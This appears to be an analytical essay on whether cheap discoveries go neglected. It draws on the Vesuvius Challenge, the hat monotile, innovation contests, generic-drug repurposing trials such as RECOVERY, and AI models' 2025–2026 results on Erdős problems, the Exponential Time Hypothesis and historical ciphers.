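The 2023 winners had read only about 5% of one scroll. The next goal was to read 90% of four scrolls in 2024, but the Vesuvius Challenge's list of awards up to November 2026 includes no 2024 Grand Prize. In June 2026, a team read everything that survives of one scroll. Most of the Challenge's research team were hardly outsiders by then, because they had joined its staff after first arriving as contestants (Vesuvius Challenge, *We read an entire scroll*, 2026).

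More than 600 scrolls remain unopened (Marianas Variety, *Complete text of carbonized Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time*). The methods still need human help at several points, so the organisers have offered another $1 million, with a deadline of June 2027 (Vesuvius Challenge, *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*).

### A hobbyist's tile

In 2022 David Smith, a tiling enthusiast from Yorkshire, found a shape that mathematicians had sought for decades. Copies of it can cover an infinite floor, but never in a repeating pattern. Robert Berger found the first set of tiles with this property in the 1960s. His set had 20,426 different tiles, and Roger Penrose later reduced the number to two. *The Path to Aperiodic Monotiles* (Kaplan, 2025) cites Martin Gardner's 1989 statement that most mathematicians doubted a single shape could do it.

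*Planar aperiodic tile sets* (2023) describes Smith as tinkering with shapes to see what interesting patterns they made. When he got stuck, he asked Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist, for help. Kaplan's software surrounded Smith's shape with 16 complete rings of copies. No known shape that fails to cover the plane allows more than six, so Smith's almost certainly covered it. Smith, Kaplan and two mathematicians proved that it did in *An aperiodic monotile* (Smith, Myers and colleagues, 2023).

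Experts had looked hard for such a tile, but among the wrong kinds of shapes. Joseph Myers, one of Smith's co-authors, had searched trillions of shapes built from squares, hexagons or triangles and found no hint of one. Smith's shape, called the "hat", consists of just eight kites, so a computer search of small shapes built from kites would probably have found it years earlier.

The hat is therefore the clearest case here of a discovery that took little work but that the whole field overlooked. The problem was famous, anyone could work on it, and the answer was simple enough to draw on a sheet of paper. But it took little work only for someone who looked at the right kind of shape. Kaplan reports that a later search of 500 billion kite-based shapes found only one other unusual shape, a close relative of the hat that Smith had also found.

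### Counting the failures

Stories like these can't show how often outsiders succeed, because few people write about a hobbyist who spends years on a problem and finds nothing. InnoCentive's records are more informative because they include failures. Firms rejected every solution to 117 of the 166 problems, about 70%.

Even so, the success rate for research problems in general is probably below 30%. Firms chose which problems to post, and each problem needed a clear test of success. Some may have been problems that the firm thought an outsider could solve.

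InnoCentive's successes are also weak evidence that science as a whole overlooks easy discoveries. Few people outside a firm could have known about its problem before the firm posted it. The crystallographer had not overlooked the toxicology question, because nobody had asked it publicly. A successful contest shows that one company lacked the right knowledge, which is much less surprising than an entire field missing the hat tile.

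### What makes a problem cheap for an outsider

Outsiders first need a clear statement of the problem, and writing one can take a lot of expertise. TopCoder's programmers could treat antibody genes as strings of letters only because somebody already understood those genes well. Researchers who don't know which question to ask can't easily get help from a contest.

Outsiders also need a quick way to check their answers. TopCoder's contestants submitted an average of five versions each, improving them as they saw their scores. Checking is much slower when a solution needs laboratory work. InnoCentive entrants were less likely to submit a solution when the firm required physical proof that it worked. Problems with larger prizes also drew fewer entries per reader, presumably because they were harder.

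A quick score is useful only if it measures the right thing. In a separate contest linked to the Vesuvius Challenge, hundreds of teams built models to detect ink on loose papyrus fragments. The best models did very well on the fragments but did not seem to work on the unopened scrolls until Youssef Nader, another of the three winners, adapted them.

Finally, it helps if a suitable method already exists in another field. The crystallographer had one, as did many of the TopCoder programmers, whose scores rose with the number of standard techniques they combined. No such method existed for tracing crushed papyrus automatically, so the organisers had to pay people to trace it.

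### AI systems as outsiders

An AI system resembles a crowd of contestants in some ways. It can use methods from many fields and make thousands of attempts without the incentive of a prize. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that works much like a contest. A language model rewrites a program, the program receives a score, and the system selects which versions to develop further.

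One task was to combine genetic data on single cells from different laboratories without mistaking differences between laboratories for real biology. ERA produced 87 methods, of which 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The researchers asked it to create 55 of the 87 by combining pairs of earlier methods, and 24 of those 55 beat both originals. The best method overall also combined two existing techniques. ERA also produced 14 models that forecast Covid hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in a test on past data.

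A thousand copies of one AI system are less varied than a thousand people, because the copies share the same training and may all miss the same idea. InnoCentive awarded prizes for four different solutions to a single problem about delivering a food ingredient, and the winners included an aerospace physicist and the owner of a small farming business. Aygün and colleagues partly made up for the lack of variety by giving the AI system ERA summaries of different papers to start from.

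ERA also depended on scientists to choose the tasks and define the scores. In every contest described here, experts had to turn a vague research problem into a precise one. An AI that could do this would save more human work than one that only competes.

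## Are there cheap drug trials that nobody has a reason to run?

Outsiders did well in contests partly because somebody had already turned the problem into a precise question. Medicine has thousands of precise, unanswered questions, such as whether a particular old drug helps people with a particular disease, and randomised trials can answer them. But once generic copies of the drug are on sale, no company can profit from the answer, as with the imaginary heartburn tablet for hearing loss. Neglect of this kind has been measured better than any other.

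### Metformin and cancer

In 1995 the FDA approved a brand of metformin for diabetes, and generic copies followed in 2002. Over the next few years, cancer doctors gathered tentative evidence that metformin might also treat or prevent cancer. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) reports that no company wanted to pay for a trial. One oncologist was ready to begin around 2002, but the companies pulled out when they realised the results would arrive after their patent had expired.

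A company could probably have patented the use of metformin against cancer, but the patent would have been worthless. Generic manufacturers can leave a patented use off their labels, and doctors can still prescribe the cheap tablets for it, which is known as off-label use. The company could not have seen which prescriptions were for cancer. Even if it could have, the people clearly infringing the patent would have been the patients, and companies are reluctant to sue cancer patients.

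None of this matters while one company is the only seller, because it earns money on every prescription, whatever the disease, and a new use brings in new sales. If companies stop developing new uses because they lack a reward, that work should end at about the time generic competition becomes possible.

### What happens when generics arrive

Budish and colleagues followed 990 drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014. They estimated how long each drug's market exclusivity lasted, the period in which the original company can keep generic copies off the market. The median was about 13 years.

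In the tenth year before exclusivity ended, 7% of the drugs gained an approved new use. The share then fell steadily and was close to zero once exclusivity was over. Of the 511 new uses the FDA approved for these drugs, only 23 came after exclusivity ended. *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses* (Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar drop among 197 drugs that had gone generic.

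FDA approvals probably exaggerate the drop in research, because university scientists can test an old drug and change how doctors use it without anyone applying for a new label. Publicly funded papers on the drugs in the larger sample held steady at around ten per drug each year, and the decline in papers came entirely from privately funded ones. Some drugs also remained in clinical trials after their exclusivity ended, when public funders were still pursuing new uses but companies had largely stopped.

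### Had the good uses run out?

Depletion could also explain why new uses stop appearing. A company might test a drug against the most promising diseases first and have none left worth testing after 13 years. Budish and colleagues argue against this explanation with two further comparisons.

Companies usually patent a drug before they test it in people, so longer trials leave less patent protection once the drug reaches the market. In the sample, a drug's first patent gave about 5 years of protection at the 10th percentile and 15 years at the 90th. Each additional year was associated with 0.02 more new uses per drug, which suggests that companies had not already tried everything worth trying.

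This comparison works only if the length of a drug's trials is unrelated to how many other diseases it could treat, which may not be quite true. Trials are long for diseases that progress slowly, such as Alzheimer's, and a drug for one slow disease may be most useful against other slow diseases, where each new use also takes longer to test.

The other comparison involves fixed-dose combinations, which are single pills containing two or more drugs, such as the HIV pill Truvada. A generic copy of one ingredient can't replace the combination, so a company can protect the combination even after losing exclusivity on that ingredient. Approvals for combinations more than doubled in the year exclusivity ended and stayed high afterwards. Companies evidently still had ideas for the old ingredient and pursued the ones they could protect from generic competition. However, putting two known drugs in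 one pill may take no new medical insight, so this is only indirect evidence that untested uses remained.

The history of medicine makes it unlikely that new uses for old drugs will run out early. Doctors had used aspirin for half a century before anyone recognised that it protects the heart, and that use took nearly 40 more years to become common. Thalidomide, which companies first sold for morning sickness, won approval for leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006.

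### From 0.02 uses a year to $10 trillion

Budish and colleagues estimate how many more uses companies would have developed with 5 or 20 extra years of enforceable protection.

| Step | 5 extra years | 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Missing uses per drug, at 0.02 a year | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Missing uses across about 2,000 drugs | 200 | 800 |
| Value per year, at $0.5 billion per use | $100 billion | $400 billion |
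| Value of all future years today | $2.5 trillion | $10 trillion |

The $0.5 billion a year assumes that a typical new drug gives 10,000 patients annually one extra year of healthy life each, valued at $100,000. That comes to $1 billion a year, which is halved because new uses tend to be less valuable than original ones. Dividing the annual figure by 0.04, a discount rate of 5% minus population growth of 1%, converts it to today's value.

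The estimate in trillions is much less certain than the 0.02 figure. Its last step assumes that a new use keeps its value forever, although better treatments eventually replace most drugs. If 5% of the value disappeared each year, the total would be about $1.1 trillion to $4.4 trillion. Some patients already benefit because their doctors prescribe the drug off label. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the trials. Budish and colleagues call their estimate rough and offer it only to show the scale of the problem.

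The number of missing uses has some independent support, at least at the low end. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues estimate that the 197 drugs they studied would have gained 134 new uses instead of 116 if generic competition had not discouraged companies, which works out to 0.09 missing uses per drug.

These figures also limit how large this kind of neglect can be. The 2,000 drugs have roughly 3,000 approved uses, so another 200 to 800 would add 7% to 25%. Budish and colleagues estimate that total value would rise by 3% to 12%, because the missing uses are worth less on average. That would be a very good return on some trials, but it wouldn't transform medicine. There could be more undiscovered uses than this, since the estimate covers only those that companies would have pursued if they could have owned them.

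### How RECOVERY made trials cheap

Whether these missing uses count as cheap discoveries depends on what a trial costs. A common estimate for a trial of a new drug is about $41,000 per patient, though *How Inefficient are Clinical Trials?*, by the blogger learninghealthadam, notes that precise figures are hard to find. *Evidence for the People* (Landray, 2024) reports that RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid treatments that began in March 2020, cost roughly $500 per patient. Landray helped lead RECOVERY, so he is not a neutral judge.

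*Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers kept the work to a minimum. Patients received a three-page information leaflet, and hospital staff trained themselves in 20 minutes. A doctor filled in a one-page online form when a patient joined and another after 28 days, or sooner if the patient died or went home. The organisers took most other information from records that the National Health Service (NHS) already kept. They also tested several drugs at once, so they could compare more than one drug against the same group of patients on ordinary care.

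Organisers of conventional trials often exclude many kinds of patient, collect extra samples and check forms against hospital files. Landray cites an estimate that monitoring and auditing account for 25% to 40% of trial costs. He adds that the consent documents for four large Covid trials averaged 8,000 words.

One of the first drugs RECOVERY tested was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. The comparison included 6,425 patients, and the results came out on 16 June 2020, less than three months after the first patient joined. Dexamethasone reduced deaths by up to a third among patients with severe breathing problems, according to UKRI's *The RECOVERY trial*. The medical news site the limbic reported that Landray later cited an estimate of 600,000 lives saved worldwide. At $500 per patient, the dexamethasone comparison cost about $3 million, or $5 for each life saved.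 Even if the estimate of lives is ten times too high, the cost was only about $50 per life.

Most trials could not match RECOVERY's low cost. It counted deaths within 28 days, which appear in official records, whereas a cancer trial may have to follow patients for a decade. The NHS also gave it a ready-made network of hospitals and records. Landray replies that neither the NHS nor the use of old drugs fully explains the low cost, because RECOVERY also recruited nearly 1,000 patients in Nepal and tested new drugs.

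The pandemic itself may have mattered more than RECOVERY's simple design. RECOVERY is now testing dexamethasone for influenza, and its *Development Safety Update Report (DSUR)* (2026) records that only 569 patients joined in the 27 months to March 2026, even though the trial now has hospitals in 15 countries. Hospitals were full of Covid patients in the spring of 2020, and a simple design can't make up for a shortage of suitable patients.

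### Old drugs that worked

Several other trials have recently found valuable uses for old drugs. Martling, Hed Myrberg and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dose Aspirin for PI3K-Altered Localized Colorectal Cancer*, tested aspirin in people with bowel cancer. Earlier studies had suggested that aspirin worked best against tumours with certain mutations, so they screened nearly 3,000 patients and found relevant mutations in 37%. They then gave 626 of the patients with these mutations either a low daily dose of aspirin or a placebo for three years.

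Among patients with the main group of mutations, the cancer returned within three years in 7.7% of those on aspirin and 14.1% of those on placebo. This result only just reached statistical significance, so the true benefit could be much smaller, although patients with related mutations seemed to benefit about as much. Severe adverse events were more common with aspirin, affecting 16.8% of patients compared with 11.6% on placebo.

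Steroids seem to help with ordinary pneumonia too. In *A Pragmatic Trial of Glucocorticoids for Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2025), researchers gave a ten-day course to half of 2,180 patients in 18 Kenyan public hospitals. Within 30 days, 22.6% of the patients on steroids died, compared with 26.0% of the others. That is about one death prevented for every 29 patients treated.

### Old drugs that failed

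Budish and colleagues use a trial of metformin for breast cancer as an example of research that a government could pay for directly. Public agencies and charities had already paid for one, and metformin did badly in it. *Effect of metformin vs placebo on invasive disease-free survival*, by Goodwin, Chen and colleagues, describes the trial, in which 3,649 patients, nearly all women, took metformin or a placebo for up to five years. In the main group, 2.78 of every 100 patients on metformin died or had invasive cancer each year, compared with 2.74 on the placebo. Severe side effects were also more common with metformin.

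A trial in advanced prostate cancer was more ambiguous. It included 1,874 patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Metformin in Metastatic Prostate Cancer*. MedMedia News' *No survival benefit with metformin in prostate cancer, trial finds* (2025) reports a median survival of 67.4 months with metformin and 61.8 months without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled out a modest one. Metformin, the most famous example of a neglected drug, now looks much less promising, though it might still prevent cancer or work against other types.

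Companies sometimes find a way to profit from an old drug. After colchicine, an old anti-inflammatory, showed encouraging results in heart patients, a company won FDA approval in June 2023 to sell its own version for cardiovascular disease, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Colchicine falls flat in large heart attack trial*. But even a few successful trials may not settle whether a drug works. In a larger trial the following year, about 3,500 people took colchicine after a heart attack, and it did not reduce their risk of further heart trouble over a median of three years (American College of Cardiology, *Colchicine in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, 2024).

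### How often does a promising old drug work?

RECOVERY is the best trial to start with because its organisers reported their failures as well as their successes. They completed 16 comparisons of Covid treatments. Five treatments reduced deaths in at least some patients, ten had no clear benefit, and higher doses of steroids increased deaths among patients who did not need a ventilator or similar support.

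Ten of the treatments were drugs that doctors already used for other diseases, and three of those worked: dexamethasone and the arthritis drugs tocilizumab and baricitinib. Of the five cheapest and most familiar (dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine, azithromycin, aspirin and colchicine), only dexamethasone worked.

Adding the five trials in cancer, pneumonia and heart disease brings the total to 5 successes out of 15. Even if these trials were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. They are not random, because researchers picked these drugs from many candidates and successful trials attract more attention. One in ten is probably a safer guess for the next few hundred candidates, which would presumably be weaker than those chosen first.

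Suppose one trial in ten succeeds and each enrols 5,000 patients. At RECOVERY's cost per patient, a trial costs $2.5 million and a success costs $25 million. At $41,000 per patient, a success costs about $2 billion. If a new use is worth $0.5 billion a year to society, even the expensive trials pay for themselves in about four years, and the cheap ones do so in under three weeks. The case for running more trials therefore holds even if nine in ten fail. Whether a success is cheap depends mostly on whether researchers can copy RECOVERY's methods for that disease.

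### Who would pay?

Longer patents would not help once generics are on sale, because companies can't enforce the patents they can already get. ITIF's *Missing Markets for Innovation*, a commentary from an American technology think tank, recommends clearer rules on what companies can patent and no cuts to existing exclusivity periods. Those measures could encourage companies to develop new uses earlier in a drug's life, but would do little for a drug like metformin.

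ITIF also suggests that public funders such as the NIH pay for trials, and that governments promise to buy successful treatments or pay extra when doctors use an old drug for a newly proven purpose. Insurers could in principle use health records to see which disease each prescription was for, and pay more for the new use. But this would require a lot of patient surveillance and would make some old drugs expensive again.

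Direct funding is simplest when the government already knows which trial it wants, but a prize for success is more useful when companies know better than the government which drugs are likely to work. A company will compete only if the prize multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost of the trial. For a $25 million trial with a one-in-ten chance of success, the prize has to be more than $250 million.

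If the government doesn't know the chance of success, Budish and colleagues show that the prize with the smallest worst-case loss is

prize = √(cost of the trial × value of success)

If success is worth $2.5 billion and the trial costs $25 million, this again gives $250 million. The government would overpay for a drug that was almost certain to work, and would get no trial if the company thought the drug's chance of success was below 10%.

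### Are ideas or trials in short supply?

Researchers had already thought of using metformin against cancer, aspirin against bowel tumours and steroids against pneumonia, but finding the money and patients to test these uses took years. The metformin trial in breast cancer began enrolling in 2010, eight years after the drug went generic, and followed patients until 2020.

Dexamethasone is a more extreme case, because many experts thought it was a bad idea. A doctor who worked on RECOVERY recalled in an article for Gavi, the vaccine alliance, that many colleagues considered it the least promising of the drugs. Landray says people wrote to tell him not to test it, because suppressing a sick patient's immune system was dangerous. Experts asked to choose the single best candidate might well have passed over the drug that saved the most lives.

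AI can produce many more candidates. Every Cure, a nonprofit, uses it to search for new uses of existing drugs, and other groups look for clues in genetic data, patient records and automated laboratory tests. About 2,000 approved compounds and 8,000 rare diseases make about 16 million possible pairs, which a computer can rank even though people could never read about them all.

A longer list of candidates would do little good if researchers can't test the ones they already have. Finding 200 to 800 new uses at a success rate of one in ten would take 2,000 to 8,000 trials. With 5,000 patients each, those trials would need 10 million to 40 million patients, roughly 200 to 800 times as many as RECOVERY had enrolled by 2024. Testing several drugs on the same patients would reduce the number, but it would still be very large. Many rare diseases don't have 5,000 patients to enrol. Budish and colleagues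 suspect that the missing market is growing as better data make it cheaper to spot possible uses. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects trials to become a tighter limit if AI speeds up the laboratory work that comes before them.

Better candidates would help more than a longer list, as Scannell argues about new drugs. If AI raised the success rate of trials from one in ten to three in ten, each success would take about three trials instead of ten. AI could also help identify the patients most likely to benefit, as the aspirin trial did using tumour mutations. But a system trained on the medical literature of early 2020 might have underrated dexamethasone, as experts did.

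## What did AI find when set to work on thousands of open problems?

Mathematicians can often test an idea with a pen or a computer, whereas a drug trial may need thousands of patients. In 2025 and 2026, companies and hobbyists set AI models to work on long lists of open mathematical problems. These efforts are the closest anyone has come to an experiment in making research labour cheap. Some of the companies and hobbyists counted the problems they tried as well as those they solved, which gives a rough measure of how many discoveries were easy to make.

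### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, ranging from famous conjectures to remarks that hardly anyone followed up. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom (not the economist Nicholas Bloom) began collecting them on a website. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

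On the website, "open" meant little more than that somebody had looked for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of the open problems. Scientific American reported that within months AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved list, mostly by searching the literature. On Christmas morning, a student named Kevin Barreto posted an AI's solution to problem 333. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first solution an AI had found entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

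These answers took little effort to find because somebody had already worked them out. A field can evidently lose track of its own results, but that isn't evidence of discoveries that nobody had made.

New solutions were rarer at first. In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody found an earlier solution, although the mathematician Terence Tao noted that people had proved similar results by similar methods. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that the website listed as open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

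Tao noticed that the more of the work AI had done, the simpler the solution tended to be. He thought this was partly because people could run AI on a large number of obscure problems, many with straightforward answers. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports his estimate that AI could solve 1% to 2% of the open problems with little human help, which would be about 7 to 13 of 652. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt compared the open problems that AI had solved by then to the easy or middling questions in an international school contest. Trained mathematicians could surely have solved problems like that, so these were real cases of neglect, though there weren't many of them.

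Barreto and Price also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. Mastroianni's worry that people look only for discoveries they think are there may apply to language models too.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt (Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*).

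Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. (The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, put the figure at about 45% in November.) OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument in one and a construction the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

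The table compares the release with three earlier attempts for which the number of failures is also known. The hard problems in the third row come from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), a benchmark for which Thomas Bloom chose the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open.

| When | Who | Problems tried | New solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
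| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Late summer 2026 | Best of five models, at $300 a problem | 68 hard ones | 2 | 3% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | about 4,000 | 234 in full, 138 in part | 6% in full, 9% in all |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the problems differed in difficulty. DeepMind's nine in May were also less impressive than they look. They were formal statements drawn from seven problems, only four of which Adamczewski and Bloom count as clearly settled. But the success rate rose over the year even though the later problems were, if anything, harder. The October results include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, though AI systems compiled that list.

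Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took three hours of computing, worth between $100 and $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on the whole set, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. $11,000 is perhaps a month or two of a mathematician's salary. OpenAI had also reported ten advances in August, and said the tokens needed to find them cost about $2,000 in total (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

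So this model solved about one in eleven of these problems with little effort and didn't solve the rest. That rate doesn't apply to open questions in general. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and a problem usually gets onto a list because somebody found it interesting and couldn't solve it. Questions that nobody has thought to ask might be much easier.

### Results that took more than one prompt

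In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, equivalent to one agent running continuously for about a century. Some of the labour may have been human. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

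Navier–Stokes was not a neglected problem, since it carried a $1 million prize. Neither was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026 after more than 160 years of attempts. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line in the complex plane. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced.

A month earlier, the October release had included a partial result, a proof that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver. One mathematician said a person who proved this would have won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, "no questions asked" (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026)). The proof is 199 pages long and did not come from the standard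 procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

The costs vary as one would expect from the imaginary list of 100 discoveries, where a few take little work and others take hundreds of times as much. For the hardest problems, large numbers of agents seem to have substituted for decades of human effort.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each like "x is true or y is true or z is false", can all be satisfied at once. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations of true and false to check. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT must also take exponential time, growing at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists had assumed it in many proofs that other problems are hard.

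In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it. Samoilova (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine N+1 that the two models did so independently. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves a puzzle with n variables in time 2^o(n), so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. If the exponent were n divided by its logarithm to base 2, for example, a puzzle with 1,024 variables would take about 2^102 steps instead of 2^1024. Anthropic's model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Lean has checked both refutations.

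Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If people could simplify the result that quickly, a person who looked in the right place could probably have found it. Few people may have looked, because researchers who build on an assumption have little reason to spend years attacking it. But simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one, since the hardest part may be learning that the hypothesis is false. The researchers may also have used AI to simplify the proof.

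The near-simultaneous discovery doesn't settle the question either. The problem may have become easier for everyone at once, as may have happened with the four groups who found the same way to tell knots apart. Here the cause would be a new generation of models.

Whether or not the discovery was neglected, it has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

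### Old ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, people using ordinary AI models also solved dozens of historical ciphers. The news agency AFP reported that the engineer Carter Church took six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

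Neglect is a plausible explanation. Decoding a general's letter brings little money and rarely helps a career, so most of the ciphers had probably received only a few weeks of anyone's attention. Like a proof, a solution is easy to check, because a wrong key produces gibberish. However, hobbyists had had the list and earlier AI models for years, and most of the ciphers were solved within weeks of one another, which suggests that the new models had abilities the earlier ones lacked.

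### Neglected, or newly within reach?

If AI solves a problem for $200, people may have overlooked an easy discovery, or the problem may have been very hard for people and easy for AI. The most direct evidence for which is true is how much people had already worked on the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website revived interest, and that the solutions were small changes to well-known techniques. They name three exceptions, all famous problems with a long record of papers and partial results.

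The October problems look more like the exceptions. One of them was Barnette's conjecture, about whether certain networks always contain a route that visits every point exactly once. Jake Boggan, an amateur quoted by Willison (2026), had spent thousands of hours on it over 24 years. Another was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. A third problem, whether random choices help computers with very little memory, had occupied a whole community of researchers. More human attention alone would probably not have solved these problems soon.

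A fixed set of problems gives a cleaner comparison as models improve. Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models on their 68 hard problems, giving each the same budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026). If patient searching were all that these problems had needed, the weaker models should have solved some too.

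More attempts with the same model helped much less. The original test cost Adamczewski and Bloom about $20,000. Further runs of GPT-6 Astra brought the total to more than $220,000 and raised the number of solutions from two to five. They tried 56 of the remaining problems between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. The extra runs weren't a controlled test, but the failures are consistent with a few problems being easy for a given model and most being out of its reach.

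Proof length is a less reliable guide. People are unlikely to have merely overlooked a 199-page proof, but they might have overlooked a short one. The model's proof that no algorithm can tell which equations of a certain kind have solutions in fractions takes 62 pages and relies on two other new results from the same release. But AI-written papers can also be long because they are badly written. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and she still thinks a more natural proof may exist.

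The methods were often familiar. Even for the Riemann result, the model described its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two October problems that had almost nothing else in common. In May, OpenAI's model had solved Erdős's unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, and people improved on the result within weeks. The model used tools from a distant branch of number theory. The protein crystallographer on InnoCentive also succeeded by bringing a standard method to a field that didn't use it.

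Even when a discovery uses familiar methods, somebody has to find the right ones among thousands of techniques and then carry out a long calculation without knowing whether it will lead anywhere. Thomas Bloom says AI often succeeds by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed" (quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*). A person could have followed such a path, but only by giving up many others that looked just as good. These successes therefore reflect AI's greater reach more than human neglect, though the discoveries can look neglected in hindsight because all the pieces were available. The Unique Games proof is an exception to the use of familiar methods, because it relies on a mathematical code that Moshkovitz calls completely new and bizarre.

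### Looking for the wrong answer

Some famous problems may have stayed open because nearly everyone expected the wrong answer. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but the model found a counterexample. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also widely believed before it was refuted. Aaronson and a colleague posed a problem about quantum computers in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

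Erdős problem 74 is the best example. It concerns infinite networks that are almost "bipartite", meaning that their points can nearly be split into two groups with every link running between the groups. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that colouring such a network so that no two linked points share a colour could still require infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra proved them wrong by showing that three colours always suffice when the network is close enough to bipartite.

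The argument is elementary, and the model succeeded in all six attempts, once for only $47. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions contain three different arguments. A mathematician who had set out to disprove the conjecture might well have succeeded decades ago. Like the hat tile, it was a well-known problem with a solution that took little work for anyone who looked in the right direction. But the other four models could have looked in that direction too, and they failed, so the amount of work still depends on who is looking.

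This kind of neglect probably explains only a minority of the results. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%, and not every counterexample was a surprise.

The early Erdős solutions are therefore the best evidence for neglect, and they made up a percent or two of the open problems. Most of the later results seem to come from AI's greater ability. Mathematics should have relatively few neglected problems, because it needs little money or equipment and solving a famous problem brings great prestige. A field with more obstacles could have a larger backlog of neglected problems.

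### Why mathematics may be a special case

A mathematician can give an AI a problem in a few lines, and a program can then check the proof without human help. OpenAI could afford more than 3,600 failures because each cost little. If the 4,000 problems had been old drugs to test against new diseases, trials of 5,000 patients each would have required 20 million patients and, at RECOVERY's unusually low cost of $500 per patient, $10 billion.

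Easy checking may also help create AI's ability to solve such problems, because a company can train a model on millions of practice problems if a computer can mark the answers. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argues that OpenAI has disclosed too little to show whether its success would carry over to fields without such a checker. The ciphers show that it carries over at least a little, since solving them involves no formal proof, but a decoded letter is still much easier to check than a theory about Alzheimer's disease.

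Mathematicians had also posed the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. Erdős's questions were scattered across more than 1,000 papers until Thomas Bloom gathered them on a website. This gave the AI companies a ready-made list of problems, and few other sciences have such a list with answers so easy to recognise.

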